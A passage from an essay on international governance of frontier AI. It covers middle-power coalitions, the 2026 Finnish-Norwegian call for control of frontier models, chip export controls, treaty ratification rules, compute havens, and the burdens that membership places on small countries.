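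Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China because of the general hostility between the United States and China, Beijing's objections to export controls, and Western fears of Chinese spying. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to qualify for chips, much as India resents the NPT. Belfield points out that existing controls already block China's access and that his scheme would at least offer China a way to regain it.

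That is true, but Beijing would have to apply to its rival's allies for a certificate. If it refused, secret Chinese development would not break any promise, and the agreement would not cover the country Americans worry about most. The scheme is much better suited to spreading common standards among countries that buy chips. Even that could take a long time. The IAEA began work in 1957, the NPT followed a decade later, and states agreed on a standard inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

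### Beginning without either leader

On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Leaders from 20 countries and the European Union endorsed it at launch. They ask UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). This is probably the closest any large group of governments has come to endorsing the six-step argument.

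The call creates no institution and names no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among its first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help coordinate the group anyway. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027, and its prime minister has told the UN that the country will lead work on a global AI agreement.

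These "middle powers" have few chips of their own. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at roughly 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China at 15 and the European Union at 5. If those figures are right, a coalition without the United States and China could control at most about a tenth of that capacity. Its members could test each other's models, but almost none of those models might be at the frontier.

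Middle powers may have more influence through their markets than through their computing capacity. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) presents Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil join EU members in admitting only models that have passed safety tests and independent audits. Like the certificates proposed for the American market, this requirement would miss a government's secret project.

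Some middle powers also make products that AI developers cannot easily replace. Forethought, a research group, considers having these countries trade semiconductor supplies for guaranteed access to American frontier models, backed by a threat to supply China instead. It admits that this is far outside what politicians now discuss. The Netherlands, home to ASML, and Germany, home to the company that makes ASML's mirrors, endorsed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan did not, so the endorsing states could not yet threaten to withhold finished chips.

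Some campaigners want a middle-power treaty that would take effect once its members accounted for a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its population. Members would then impose growing sanctions on any country that pursued superintelligence, including the United States and China. Washington could respond by threatening or rewarding members one at a time. Gideon Rachman argues in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will deepen that dependence. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) is more hopeful because the two powers are competing for markets such as India's.

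Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* that middle powers are more likely to succeed on narrower issues. On that view, they would do better to agree on shared tests, incident reports and a register of their own chips than to attempt sanctions. If Washington and Beijing later wanted an agreement, they might adopt procedures that already worked and that neither had written. The middle powers would then have shaped the rules without forcing anyone to join.

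### What the first members risk

The most obvious danger is that early members restrain themselves while their rivals do not. Negotiators can guard against this by requiring certain states to ratify the agreement before it takes effect, but any one of those states can then block it. The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

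A rule based on shares, like the Montreal Protocol's, would not solve this for AI. If the United States has 75 per cent of computing capacity, it could satisfy a two-thirds requirement alone, whether or not China joined, and no group of countries could satisfy it without the United States. An agreement meant to restrain both countries therefore has to name both as states that must ratify before limits on training apply. Members could begin declaring sites and testing models together at once, and accept those limits only after both had ratified. This delay would protect members from being bound while a rival stays out, but a rival could still join and cheat.

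MIRI responds to the same worry by arguing that a coalition can be effective without universal membership if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. This argument is convincing for countries with few chips, but a non-member that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, however strictly the coalition controlled new chips.

Companies may also move to what Belfield calls a "compute haven", similar to a tax haven. Export controls would make it hard to equip a new data centre there, but would not stop researchers from moving. MIRI's summary cites a possible remedy, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work after the Cold War. Doing the same for leading AI researchers would be much more expensive, because companies would be bidding against governments for them.

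Small countries may face high costs for little influence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council's members would pay the regular budget, but every country that joined would have to find and monitor its own chips. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would have to move to shared, secure sites, although their owners could keep using them remotely. The draft suggests compensation such as cheap electricity or government purchase of the chips. Poorer countries could have more time to set up the paperwork, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. They should not get extra time to accept the training limits, because otherwise companies would go there to train.

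The founders' power is the hardest of these problems to correct afterwards. An agreement could limit that power by lasting for a fixed first term, or by guaranteeing a council seat to any member that met published conditions, but the founders would have to give up some control and may refuse. Countries whose exports the founders need, such as the Netherlands and South Korea, are best placed to insist on such terms, and their bargaining power is greatest before they sign.
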